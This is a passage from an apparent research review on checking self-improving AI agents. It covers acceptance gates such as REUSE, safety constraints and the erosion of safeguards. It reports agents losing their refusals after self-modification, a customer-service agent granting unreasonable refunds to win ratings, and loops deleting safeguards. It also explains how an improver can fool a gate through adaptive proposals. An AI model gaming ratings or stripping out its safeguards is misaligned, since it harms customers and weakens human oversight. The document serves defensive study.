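The human-built agent proposed all the changes in AIDE²'s main run, so the seven accepted rewrites provide no evidence about whether the discovered agents are better at proposing changes. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately by using one of the discovered agents as the improver. Each improver had three runs from the same starting agent. The discovered improver reached a score of 0.780 and the human-built one 0.782. They call the result inconclusive because the scores are noisy and further runs were too expensive.

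The Hyperagents experiments gave the most striking positive result. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had improved themselves at paper review and robotics, and used them to develop an agent that grades solutions to mathematics problems. At first they transferred the improver along with the agent that does the tasks, so both could have contributed to the result. The version of their paper dated 3 November 2026 separates the two. The table gives the median gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds.

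| Improver | Starting task agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 |
| Original | From the earlier runs | 0.100 |
| From the earlier runs | Original | 0.620 |
| From the earlier runs | From the earlier runs | 0.630 |

The first and third rows form a swap test, and the difference between them is very large. But the original task agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. The later improver had already encountered this problem in paper review, so it may mainly have learned to fix formatting errors. That would be a useful skill, but a narrower one than one might infer from the scores.

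When Zhang and colleagues started instead from a competent human-designed grader, the system raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. They measured this gain against the unmodified grader, so it doesn't show whether the system improved the grader more than the original improver could have.

### Whether the improver's gains grow

A single swap test compares only two improvers, so it can't show that progress is speeding up. The airline would have to repeat the test during the year and specify which quantity it expects to grow. Suppose its improvers from April, July and October beat January's improver by 2, 4 and 6 points from the same starting agent. The lead over January's improver grows, but each improver beats the previous one by the same 2 points.

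Hyperagents suggests that improvements can potentially accumulate from one run to the next, but its evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues let two systems keep modifying both their task agents and their improvers for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. The system that started with agents from earlier runs reached a median accuracy of 0.640, and the one that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant.

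*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a more specific test of whether an improver's experience helps it improve itself. The improver proposes one revision of itself using everything it has learned and another using only its earlier knowledge. If the first revision produces better results than both the second and the unrevised improver, the new knowledge probably helped.

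When the improver's knowledge is stored in memory or a prompt, a developer can restore the earlier text and leave everything else alone. If the improver has learned by changing its weights, restoring the old weights brings back the whole old improver, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

### What published studies report

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also took a census of how researchers support their claims. They searched for preprints with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 they found, 114 ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement. The figures below cover these 90.

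| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tests on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Tests of successive versions | 27 of the 45 that claim accumulating gains (60%) |
| Independent tests of two or more full runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A baseline with a matched budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| A swap test with a matched budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver (15%) |

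Most of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver made some relevant comparison, and in 22 of them the proposed system did better. But seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and three ran both improvers from the same start without reporting that the budgets were equal. Nine made other comparisons, such as with a different method, and three made none.

The figures for the final systems are probably too favourable. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, reading each paper and recording which tests it contained. A person then independently coded a random sample of 30 studies and disagreed with the assistant on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, sided with the person on 174 of them. Judged by the third reader's decisions, the AI-assisted coding was wrong on about 19% of the sampled entries.

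The human-coded sample contained 22 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 45% of them tested on tasks not used in selection, and 14% independently tested two or more full runs. These percentages come from few studies, but they suggest that the census overstates independent testing.

The count of swap tests is more reliable, because a separate coder who hadn't seen the earlier codes checked every study that claimed a better improver. The sample is still small, with a 95% interval of 6% to 34%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined 20 well-known works for comparison. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP had run the swap test.

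Not reporting a swap test isn't the same as failing one, so the census doesn't show how many of these improvers really were better. Cost plausibly explains why there are so few full reruns, since each rerun repeats the whole experiment. It explains the shortage of swap tests less convincingly, because the seven studies with a frozen improver had already paid for a second run and could have spent some of that money on giving both improvers the same starting system.

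## Accepting changes when the same tests are reused

An acceptance gate has to evaluate each change as it arrives, long before anyone could rerun the whole loop or compare its improvers. It usually relies on one fixed set of held-out tasks, because good tests take a lot of work to write. Reusing the same tasks can make a system look better than it is, even without any cheating in the loop.

### A loop without real gains

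Suppose the airline's improver proposes 99 changes, none of which makes the agent better or worse. The gate accepts a version whenever it scores higher than the incumbent on the same tests. Because scores depend partly on luck, a luckier version eventually replaces the original. Each later replacement has to be luckier than the one before, so the incumbent's score can only rise.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out how often this happens if each version's luck is independent. After $i$ scores, counting the original's, any of them is equally likely to be the highest, so the newest is a record with probability $1/i$. The expected number of accepted changes from $N$ proposals is therefore

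$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

which is 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, which would be weak evidence of progress without its results on outside benchmarks.

The false gain can be large. If the agent passes half of 100 tests on average, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the final version appears to have gained about 12.5 points, even though its expected gain on new tests is zero.

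Real scores aren't independent, because every version is scored on the same tests. Easy tests are easy for every version, and a version that differs from the current one by a single line will mostly pass and fail the same tests. Suppose each of the 99 versions got a different result from the original on a random 10 of the 100 tests. The best would then appear to gain about 7 points instead of 12.5. If every version passed exactly the same tests, the gate would accept none of them.

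Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore treat the calculation as a reference point rather than a limit. A developer can measure the effect in a particular loop by running the loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that can't help, and seeing how much the scores rise.

### Three sources of false acceptance

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a preprint, identify three reasons why a gate accepts changes that don't help.

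One problem comes from picking the best of several candidates. If the airline's improver writes eight versions of the confirmation line and the gate keeps the highest-scoring one, that version's score probably reflects luck as well as quality.

Another problem is repeated testing. A gate with a 5% chance of accepting a useless change has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 such changes.

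The remaining source is fitting later proposals to earlier results on the same tests. Suppose several of the simulated customers happen to be travelling with dogs. A new prompt line about pets raises the score, so the improver writes more lines about pets, and the score rises again. Real customers rarely bring dogs, so they notice no difference.

Picking the best candidate and testing repeatedly would cause errors even if the airline wrote new tests for every round. Standard statistical corrections can handle both problems by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. But these corrections assume that nobody used the test results to design the candidates.

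In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show that this assumption can fail badly. They describe an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions where contestants guess yes-or-no labels that the organiser keeps secret.

1. The attacker submits many random lists of guesses.
2. The attacker keeps the lists that scored better than half.
3. For each item, the attacker submits the majority answer among the lists kept.

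Each of these lists is right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's items, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 4,000 items and 500 random lists, the vote would score about 58%, although it would be no better than a coin toss on other items. A Bonferroni correction for 501 tests would require a lead of about 3 points, so the vote would easily pass.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

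The airline could avoid the problem by writing new tests for every decision, but 200 rounds of 2,000 tests each would require 400,000 of them. Earlier remedies instead limit how much each use of the tests reveals.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout, a test set that the analyst can query only through an algorithm. If a model's score on the holdout is close to its score on the training data, the algorithm returns the training score, which the analyst already knew. If the two differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit.

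They tested the idea on data with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and the holdout, and combined them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63%. The reusable holdout prevented this overfitting.

The Ladder is simpler. It releases a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. When an attacker submits random lists, new records become rarer, as they do in the loop without real gains, so the attacker learns something from only a few lists. After $k$ submissions on $n$ items, this attack can cause an error in an ordinary leaderboard that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's error grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whatever the contestants do.

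Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the rankings hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that studies of other reused benchmarks found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that people who check only whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. An improver that reads every score in its logs may not get the same protection.

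### How REUSE decides

The Ladder keeps a leaderboard's best score accurate, but a gate must also check whether each change it accepts is a real improvement. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution) to do this.

1. The developer sets aside a random sample of $n$ tasks of the kind the agent will face. The improver has separate development data, which it can use freely.
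2. In each round, the improver proposes $K$ candidates.
3. The gate runs the incumbent and each candidate on the $n$ tasks. It counts the tasks that only the candidate passes ($n_+$) and those that only the incumbent passes ($n_-$).
4. A candidate qualifies if a statistical test on these two counts gives a result below a limit, which depends on the round and on the number of earlier acceptances.
5. If several candidates qualify, the gate accepts the one with the largest gain.
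6. The improver learns which candidate the gate accepted, if any, but sees no scores.

The test in step 4 is a paired sign test. It ignores tasks that both versions pass or both fail. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, its chance of winning each remaining task is at most one half. With $M = n_+ + n_-$ such tasks, the p-value is the chance of getting at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin:

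$$P\left(\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge n_+\right)$$

The confirmation line reduced wrong cancellations from 12 to 3 in 400 conversations. If those 3 were also among the original 12, the new version fixed 9 conversations and made none worse, so the p-value is $1/2^9$, or about 0.002.

The limit comes from an error budget $\alpha$, such as 5%, that must cover the whole run. The improver's proposals can depend on the test tasks only through the gate's past decisions, and we can count the possible sequences of those decisions. If the gate has accepted $p$ changes before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways to choose the rounds with an acceptance and $K^p$ ways to choose the winners.

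For any one of these histories, the improver would have produced the same candidates whatever the test tasks were, so an ordinary sign test is valid for them. Nobody knows beforehand which history will occur, so REUSE reserves part of the budget for every one. If $H$ is the number of possible histories, found by multiplying those two counts, each candidate's share is

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\times(p+1)(p+2)\times K\times H}$$

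The factor $t(t+1)$ corrects for repeated testing, $K$ for picking the best of $K$ candidates, and $H$ for proposals that adapt to earlier decisions. The factor $(p+1)(p+2)$ splits the budget among the possible numbers of earlier acceptances. The fractions $1/(t(t+1))$ add up to 1 over all rounds, as do the fractions $1/((p+1)(p+2))$ over all $p$, so the shares never total more than $\alpha$, however long the run lasts.

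In the main version, half of each share goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. The sign test's limit in round 1 is therefore about 0.006 for a single candidate and 0.0008 for each of eight. The confirmation line would pass if it were the only candidate, but not if it were one of eight.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change accepted during the run raises the agent's expected score on tasks of the sampled kind. If $\alpha$ is 5%, at most one run in 20 on average would accept any change that doesn't raise that score. The theorem covers any improver, even one designed to fool the gate, provided it learns nothing about the test tasks except the gate's decisions.

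The gate proposed by Wang and colleagues would need around 2.7 million conversations to accept the same line, partly because it has to allow for every line the improver could write. REUSE has to allow only for what the improver would write after each possible series of decisions, but it requires the airline to keep the scores secret. Dwork and colleagues had already counted possibilities this way for a holdout that returned a single bit for each question.

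Even a yes-or-no decision reveals something about the tests. To show this, Sun and colleagues construct an improver that adds a feature to each proposal that has no effect on average but happens to raise or lower the score on these particular tests. If the gate's threshold requires a real gain, the improver adds a small one too. It learns from the acceptances which features raised the score, then combines those features into a final proposal with no real gain.

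They prove that, for one class of gates, this proposal almost certainly passes if the threshold rises too slowly with the number of acceptances. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't cover every pass-or-fail gate, but it suggests that REUSE's increasing strictness isn't just excess caution.

### How large a gain must be

The size of gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

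where $d$ is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent get different results. A true gain well above this size will probably pass, and one well below it probably won't. The table assumes a 5% error budget, eight candidates per round and different results on 10% of tasks.

| Round | Earlier acceptances | Possible histories | Detectable gain with 2,000 tasks | Detectable gain with 10,000 tasks |
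|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 2 | 2,304 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.3 trillion | 6.9 points | 3.1 points |

In round 1, $\delta$ is $0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \div 8$, or about 0.0016, and the formula gives $\sqrt{0.2 \times \ln(1280)/2000} \approx 0.027$. With 2,000 tasks, the two versions would differ on about 200, and the candidate would have to win about 127 of them. By round 10 it would have to win about 145. The threshold rises much more slowly than the number of histories because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

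These thresholds are still demanding for single edits, since a working self-edit raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's score by only 1.1 points on average. An improver can meet them by using its development data to combine several edits and submitting them together. The guarantee then covers the combination but not each edit in it, so a harmful edit could be accepted alongside several good ones.

### The forest-cover experiment

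Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts whether a patch of land has a particular type of forest. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each method 30 times with 2,000 test examples and 30 times with 10,000. They counted an acceptance as false if, on 50,000 other examples, the new version did no better than the one it replaced. The table gives the results for five of the eight methods, with gains in percentage points of accuracy.

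| Gate | False acceptances, 2,000 tests | Final gain | False acceptances, 10,000 tests | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest score | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Same rule, editing one of the top four versions | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Divide the 5% among 1,600 possible tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
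| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

The highest false acceptance rate was 20.7%, or 89 of 429, and REUSE had no false acceptances. But they did little damage here, because accepting the highest score led to almost exactly the same final accuracy as REUSE, and with 2,000 tests it overstated the total gain by only 0.43 points. REUSE's main advantage is a more reliable record. An auditor would have about three accepted changes to examine per run instead of 13, with good reason to believe that each one helped.

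The experiment provides less evidence about proposals that adapt to earlier results. Dividing the 5% among all possible tests also prevented false acceptances, even though that method doesn't correct for adaptation and its improver saw the scores. Most false acceptances in the other runs probably came from gates that treated any positive difference as an improvement.

REUSE also searched for changes differently. Its improver screened them on 20,000 development examples and, in a follow-up with 10 new runs, sent candidates to the gate only about four times per run. Sun and colleagues tried a version that used the gate in every round. This version also made no false acceptances, but with 2,000 tests it accepted an average of 1.0 changes per run, compared with 3.2 for the main version. Much of REUSE's progress therefore seems to depend on having plenty of development data.

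A smaller experiment isolates the gate's effect better. With only 500 development examples and a weaker screen, REUSE rejected all nine submitted changes that were no better than the incumbent and made no false acceptances among the 47 changes it accepted. When the researchers removed the gate's test, the loop falsely accepted six changes in 10 runs.

Thirty runs without a failure is limited evidence, since a gate that fails in one run out of 20 would have a 21% chance of the same result. The proof is a better reason to trust the method, as long as its assumptions hold.

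REUSE also calculates a lower bound on the total gain. The developer can give this bound to auditors but must hide it from the improver. One version adds up the lower bounds for each accepted change. Another compares the current system directly with the original, using a separate error budget. With 2,000 tests, the summed bound averaged 0.92 points and the direct bound averaged 3.10, when the actual gain was 7.02. The direct bound was higher in all 60 runs because it allows for uncertainty only once.

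### Limits of the guarantee

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on only one classification dataset, where testing a new version takes little computation and every answer is clearly right or wrong. Testing the incumbent and eight other versions of the airline's agent on 2,000 tasks each would take 18,000 simulated conversations in the first round. Later rounds would take slightly fewer, because the airline could reuse the incumbent's results.

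The guarantee also assumes that the test tasks represent the ones the agent will face. If the airline opens new routes, or if the agent's own changes lead customers to ask for different things, REUSE can certify a change that improves results on past requests but not on current ones. And because it tests a single score, it can accept a change that raises the average but removes a safeguard.

Withholding feedback makes the improver's job harder because it can't read the test conversations that went wrong. The airline would need a second set of conversations for diagnosing faults. Its staff would also have to avoid passing feedback to the improver indirectly. If an engineer looked at the test scores and then rewrote the improver's instructions, the proof would no longer apply.

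Sun and colleagues suggest that future versions might allow richer feedback or periodically replace the test tasks. With the present method, the airline could draw a new test set each quarter and start a fresh error budget, which would bring the threshold back down. But four budgets of 5% would allow up to a 20% chance of at least one false acceptance during the year.

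## Task and safety constraints on each change

A change that passes a gate like REUSE can really raise the agent's score and still harm customers. Suppose the airline's improver proposes that the agent read out booking details to anyone who gives a surname. Customers who have lost their reference number get help faster, so the score rises. But the agent also reveals other people's travel plans to strangers, which the score doesn't measure.

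The usual remedy is to add constraints, which a change must meet however much it improves the main score. Write $\Delta$ for the new version's result minus the incumbent's, with every measure defined so that higher is better. The gate accepts a change only if

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} \ge \delta, \qquad \Delta_j \ge -\epsilon_j \ \text{ for every protected measure } j,$$

and no test run breaches a fixed prohibition. At the airline, the target might be the share of customers who get what they asked for, with a required gain $\delta$ of 1 point. One protected measure might be the share of cancellations that the customer had agreed to, which may fall by at most 0.2 points. A prohibition might be that the agent never reveals a booking to someone who hasn't proved their identity.

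The airline could instead subtract a penalty for each harm from a single score, but then a large enough gain would outweigh any amount of harm. If one disclosure counted as much as five satisfied customers, a change that satisfied 60 more customers and disclosed 10 bookings would still raise the score. Constraints prevent this, but the small losses they allow can still add up over many changes, so the airline also needs to compare the protected measures with those of the original version.

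### The cost of testing for rare harm

A clean test is weak evidence about rare harm. If harm occurs in a fraction $r$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-r)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, a developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
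|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even if none of the airline's 400 simulated conversations contained a disclosure, they would rule out only disclosure rates above about 0.75%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a disclosure for each proposed change, or roughly 300,000 for 99 proposals.

Many acceptable changes would also fail such a test. A version with a harm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without an incident. A rule that allowed one incident would need about 4,740 runs for the same confidence.

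Developers can use fewer test runs if they test only the situations in which harm can occur. Suppose strangers ask about someone else's booking in 1 conversation in 100, and the agent can wrongly disclose a booking only in those conversations. If it did so in 0.1% of all conversations, it would be giving in to 10% of these strangers, and 29 test runs of that situation without a disclosure are enough to rule that out. This approach works only if developers have listed every dangerous situation. A self-modifying agent can create new ones, as the airline's agent did when it built a tool that cancelled tickets under another name.

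### Self-improvement without safety constraints

Self-improvement can weaken an agent's safety even when nobody attacks the agent and its training data contain nothing harmful. Shao, Ren and colleagues call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They tested agents that change their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows on each task).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its context. In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds searching for the workflow that did best on ordinary coding tasks. The table shows how often each agent refused the harmful requests. The last column gives the result after the researchers added an instruction intended to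 restore caution.

| What changed | Refused before | Refused after | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6% in the memory experiment and from 54.4% to 83.1% in the workflow experiment. The new workflow looked harmless because it only wrote three solutions and chose among them. But it favoured detailed solutions, and for a harmful request the most detailed program could also be the most dangerous.

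Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves also became less safe, and on one benchmark the decline was gradual over 200 training steps. In a simulation, by contrast, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until about round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. In the preceding rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was one simulation with 10 test questions at each check, so it shows that an abrupt change is possible but not how often one happens.

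The results for tools are harder to interpret. Agents that built a tool for one task and reused it for a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Shao and colleagues designed each case around a known type of vulnerability, and the figure isn't a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show how much self-improvement added to the risk.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, similarly finds that experience from benign tasks alone can make agents less safe in high-risk situations. The paper attributes this to agents collecting experience that is mostly about how to carry out tasks.

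A simple constraint would have caught the largest of these declines. An agent that refuses only 54.4% of harmful requests has almost no chance of refusing 20 in a row, so the airline wouldn't need 3,000 runs to notice. A gradual decline is harder to catch, because each change may stay within the allowed loss.

### Repairs that damage something else

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026 preprint) describes a gate that applies constraints to every change. After a failure, the agent writes a new rule for itself, and a program that the agent can't edit determines whether the rule stays.

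1. The program replays up to three earlier sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, in which the agent had done well on at least some measures.
2. It scores each replay from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as whether the agent completed the task and called the right tools.
3. It keeps the rule if the target measure rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

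If replay is impossible or inconclusive, the program monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes less frequent. This fallback doesn't check whether the rule causes damage elsewhere.

Tayebati and colleagues ran the system on three benchmarks with four models. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. The gate rejected 383 rules because of their replay results. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed their target failure but damaged protected behavior, so a gate that checked only the target would have kept them. About 420 rules passed replay, which means that roughly a third of the rules that fixed their target failed the protection test.

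Some of those rejections may have been due to chance, because agents behave differently from run to run and the researchers did not test whether a second replay would give the same result. The gate must also have missed some damage, since two protected sessions cover very little of what an agent does. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the gate rejected no rules.

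Agents with the system scored higher than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. The study didn't test a version that accepted every rule, so it can't show how much the gate contributed. The system increased spending by 72% and made runs take 1.7 to 7 times as long.

Approved rules may also do harm as they pile up. On AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, agents using GPT-5.6 Luna at first scored 0.017 higher than the unmodified agent on a scale from 0 to 1. By the last quarter of the run, the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70 and the agents scored 0.016 lower than the unmodified agent, even though every rule kept by replay had passed its own test. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agents may have struggled with the extra text.

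This was the clearest decline among the five configurations with data of this kind, and performance trended upwards in three of them. Its p-value was 0.022, but five independent tests would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one value that low by luck. The result is a reason to test the whole set of rules regularly, but it is weak evidence that accumulated rules usually make agents worse. Tayebati and colleagues did have a program that replayed stored sessions under all the active rules, but it looked for drops of at least 0.05 in single sessions, so it could easily miss a smaller decline spread over many tasks.

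### Prohibitions that a program can check

A prohibition is easier to enforce if a program can check it without judging how well the agent behaved. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) describes an agent system in which a language model can propose any action, but an action takes effect only with a single-use token from a separate control program.

For changes to the system itself, Soni sets five conditions, called invariants because they must hold for every change:

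- The change brings a strict, verified gain and has passed simulated attacks.
- The improver cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
- The system records where each change came from and can undo it in one step.
- At least some of the tests are fresh.
- The gate relies on externally verified correctness and ignores the model's own confidence.

A program checked all 72 possible input combinations in a simplified model of the gate, and the five invariants held in every case. Soni also built five faulty gates, each breaking one invariant, and the program caught all five. This precaution is useful because a checker with a bug might approve everything.

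The check shows only that the gate's logic is correct. The information the gate receives about whether a change improved the agent may still be wrong. For example, a "strict gain" could be a lucky result on a small test, which is the problem REUSE addresses.

Soni also ran the loop with a real model. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected one change that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy. This was a single run, and the system's developer also designed the tests. The result suggests that a strict gate can still allow large gains when a model's initial accuracy is low.

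Another of Soni's rules lets the system tighten its safety policy automatically if the change passes the tests, but requires a person to approve any loosening. In one demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. The airline could use the same rule to save reviewers' time. It would still have to keep the share of customers who get help from falling, because an agent that kept tightening its policy could end up refusing ordinary requests.

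### Updates that are unsafe only together

A change can meet every constraint when it is tested and still contribute to a failure later. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) gives the example of a rule that lets authorised users open any bank account the agent knows about. One update adds Bob to the authorised users, and another saves a bank account to the agent's memory. Either update alone is safe, but together they let Bob open the account.

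To look for such failures, they paired updates that existing self-improvement methods had produced for different parts of a harness, such as its memory and tools. They tested each pair in four versions of the harness: with neither update, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. They counted a failure only if the first three versions were safe, each update alone left the agent as useful as before, and the agent's actions showed that the harm came from the combination.

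| Benchmark | Pairs with safe individual updates | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together, even though each update and each pair was safe. Nobody had designed the updates to cause harm. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the pairs and tasks, so they don't indicate how often an ordinary improvement loop would produce such a failure.

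The number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. In a harness with three kinds of component and 50 stored items of each kind, one new item creates 2,600 new combinations across components, and testing each of them only 29 times would take about 75,000 runs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore move part of the checking to the time of use. Their monitor keeps a map of stored items that might be dangerous together, and updates only the part of the map near a new item. It tracks which items the agent is using. If all the items in a mapped combination are in use, it checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. With the monitor, at most 1.27% of the pairs on any benchmark still failed, and it checked only 20% to 34% of the agents' proposed actions. Its main weakness is that a language model helps decide which combinations belong on the map, so the monitor can miss a danger that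 the model fails to detect.

### Masked erosion

When two safeguards prevent the same error, a dangerous deletion can also look harmless. Suppose the airline's agent has the prompt line "confirm before any cancellation" and code that blocks cancellations until the customer has typed "yes". The improver deletes the prompt line. Wrong cancellations don't increase, because the code still blocks them, and the average conversation gets shorter. Even a gate with a strict limit on wrong cancellations would accept the change. Months later, the airline moves to a new booking system in which the block doesn't work, and nothing prevents wrong cancellations.

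In the preprint *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) study how improvement loops can gradually lose overlapping safeguards, which they call masked erosion. The deletion of a safeguard is masked if the remaining safeguards keep harm low.

Their main test uses AppWorld. The agent has notes containing login details for several apps, and in some tasks the relevant note contains another person's working login. A program detects whether the agent uses that login to do anything in the other person's account. The original harness has four written safeguards:

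- a label on each note that names its owner,
- an instruction to use a login from the notes only if it matches the requester's own,
- an instruction to check after logging in that the account is the right one, and
- a general rule against using other people's logins.

So and colleagues measured the rate of harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards, from none to all four. They call a combination protected if the agent misuses a login in at most 5% of the tasks that contain the trap. The safeguard margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would make a combination unprotected:

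$$m(T) = \min\{\,|T \setminus T'| : T' \subseteq T,\; h(T') > 0.05\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the set of safeguards in place, $T'$ is the set that remains after some are gone, and $h(T')$ is the harm rate with only $T'$ in place. The table shows some of the harm rates for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the study.

| Safeguards in place | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.0% |
| Owner labels only | 0.0% |
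| Matching rule only | 0.8% |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% |
| General rule only | 16.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

The full set of safeguards has a margin of 2, because removing any one of them leaves the agent protected, but removing both the owner labels and the matching rule leaves a harm rate of 5.8%, barely over the limit. With a limit of 10%, the margin would be 3. A harness with only the owner labels has a margin of 1, even though its measured harm rate is the same as the full set's.

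A gate is very unlikely to detect a masked deletion from the harm it causes. On average, these deletions led to new harm in 1.6% of the trap tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left the agent unprotected. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four trap tasks, so it would expose a typical masked deletion only about 6% of the time. Even a masked deletion that raised the harm rate to the 5% limit would show up in at most 19% of such batches. When So and colleagues recalculated past AppWorld decisions with an added penalty for harm, the gate accepted about 56% of masked deletions regardless of the penalty's size.

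### Safeguards lost to luck and to real gains

The study ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard per round, usually for eight rounds, and the study recorded whether the gate allowed each deletion. In the other 18, a language model could rewrite the harness freely. The results are therefore better evidence of how gates respond to repeated deletion proposals than of how often real improvers make them.

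On AppWorld, the safeguards made little difference to how many tasks the agent completed, so chance determined the result of most comparisons. A gate that accepted any higher score allowed 48% of the safeguard deletions, and five of its six loops ended unprotected. The deletions brought no lasting benefit, since the final agents solved 35.8% of new tasks that contained no trap, compared with 40.0% for the original agent. A gate that required a statistically significant gain allowed only 4% of the deletions, and all six of its loops stayed protected.

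Statistical control of false gains therefore helps when a safeguard doesn't lower task performance, but many safeguards do. In a second simulation, called OpsSim, the agent clears out old files and locks, and one safeguard requires it to ask the owner before deleting anything. With only three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of the tasks with all the safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting a safeguard was now a real improvement by the gate's measure, and the significance test allowed enough deletions to leave 7 of 12 loops unprotected. Lin and colleagues warn more generally that any safety mechanism inside the editable part of an agent becomes a target for optimisation.

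More thorough testing can make this worse. In one experiment, So and colleagues gave the agent enough steps that the safeguards no longer made it lose tasks. They then made some owners fail to reply, which let them control how many tasks the agent lost by asking permission. The table shows how many of six loops lost protection under the significance test for each combination they tried.

| Tasks lost by asking the owner | 20 tasks per test | 40 tasks per test | 120 tasks per test |
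|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | – | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8% | – | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – |

The significance test here is a sign test, like the one in REUSE. If the safeguard of asking the owner makes the system fail 15% of tasks, deleting it fixes about 3 tasks in a batch of 20. Three tasks fixed and none broken gives a p-value of 1/8, which isn't significant at the 5% level. In a batch of 40, the deletion fixes 5 or 6 tasks, the p-value is 1/32 or 1/64, and the gate accepts the change. The larger batch measures the gain more accurately, but the gain still comes from removing a safeguard.

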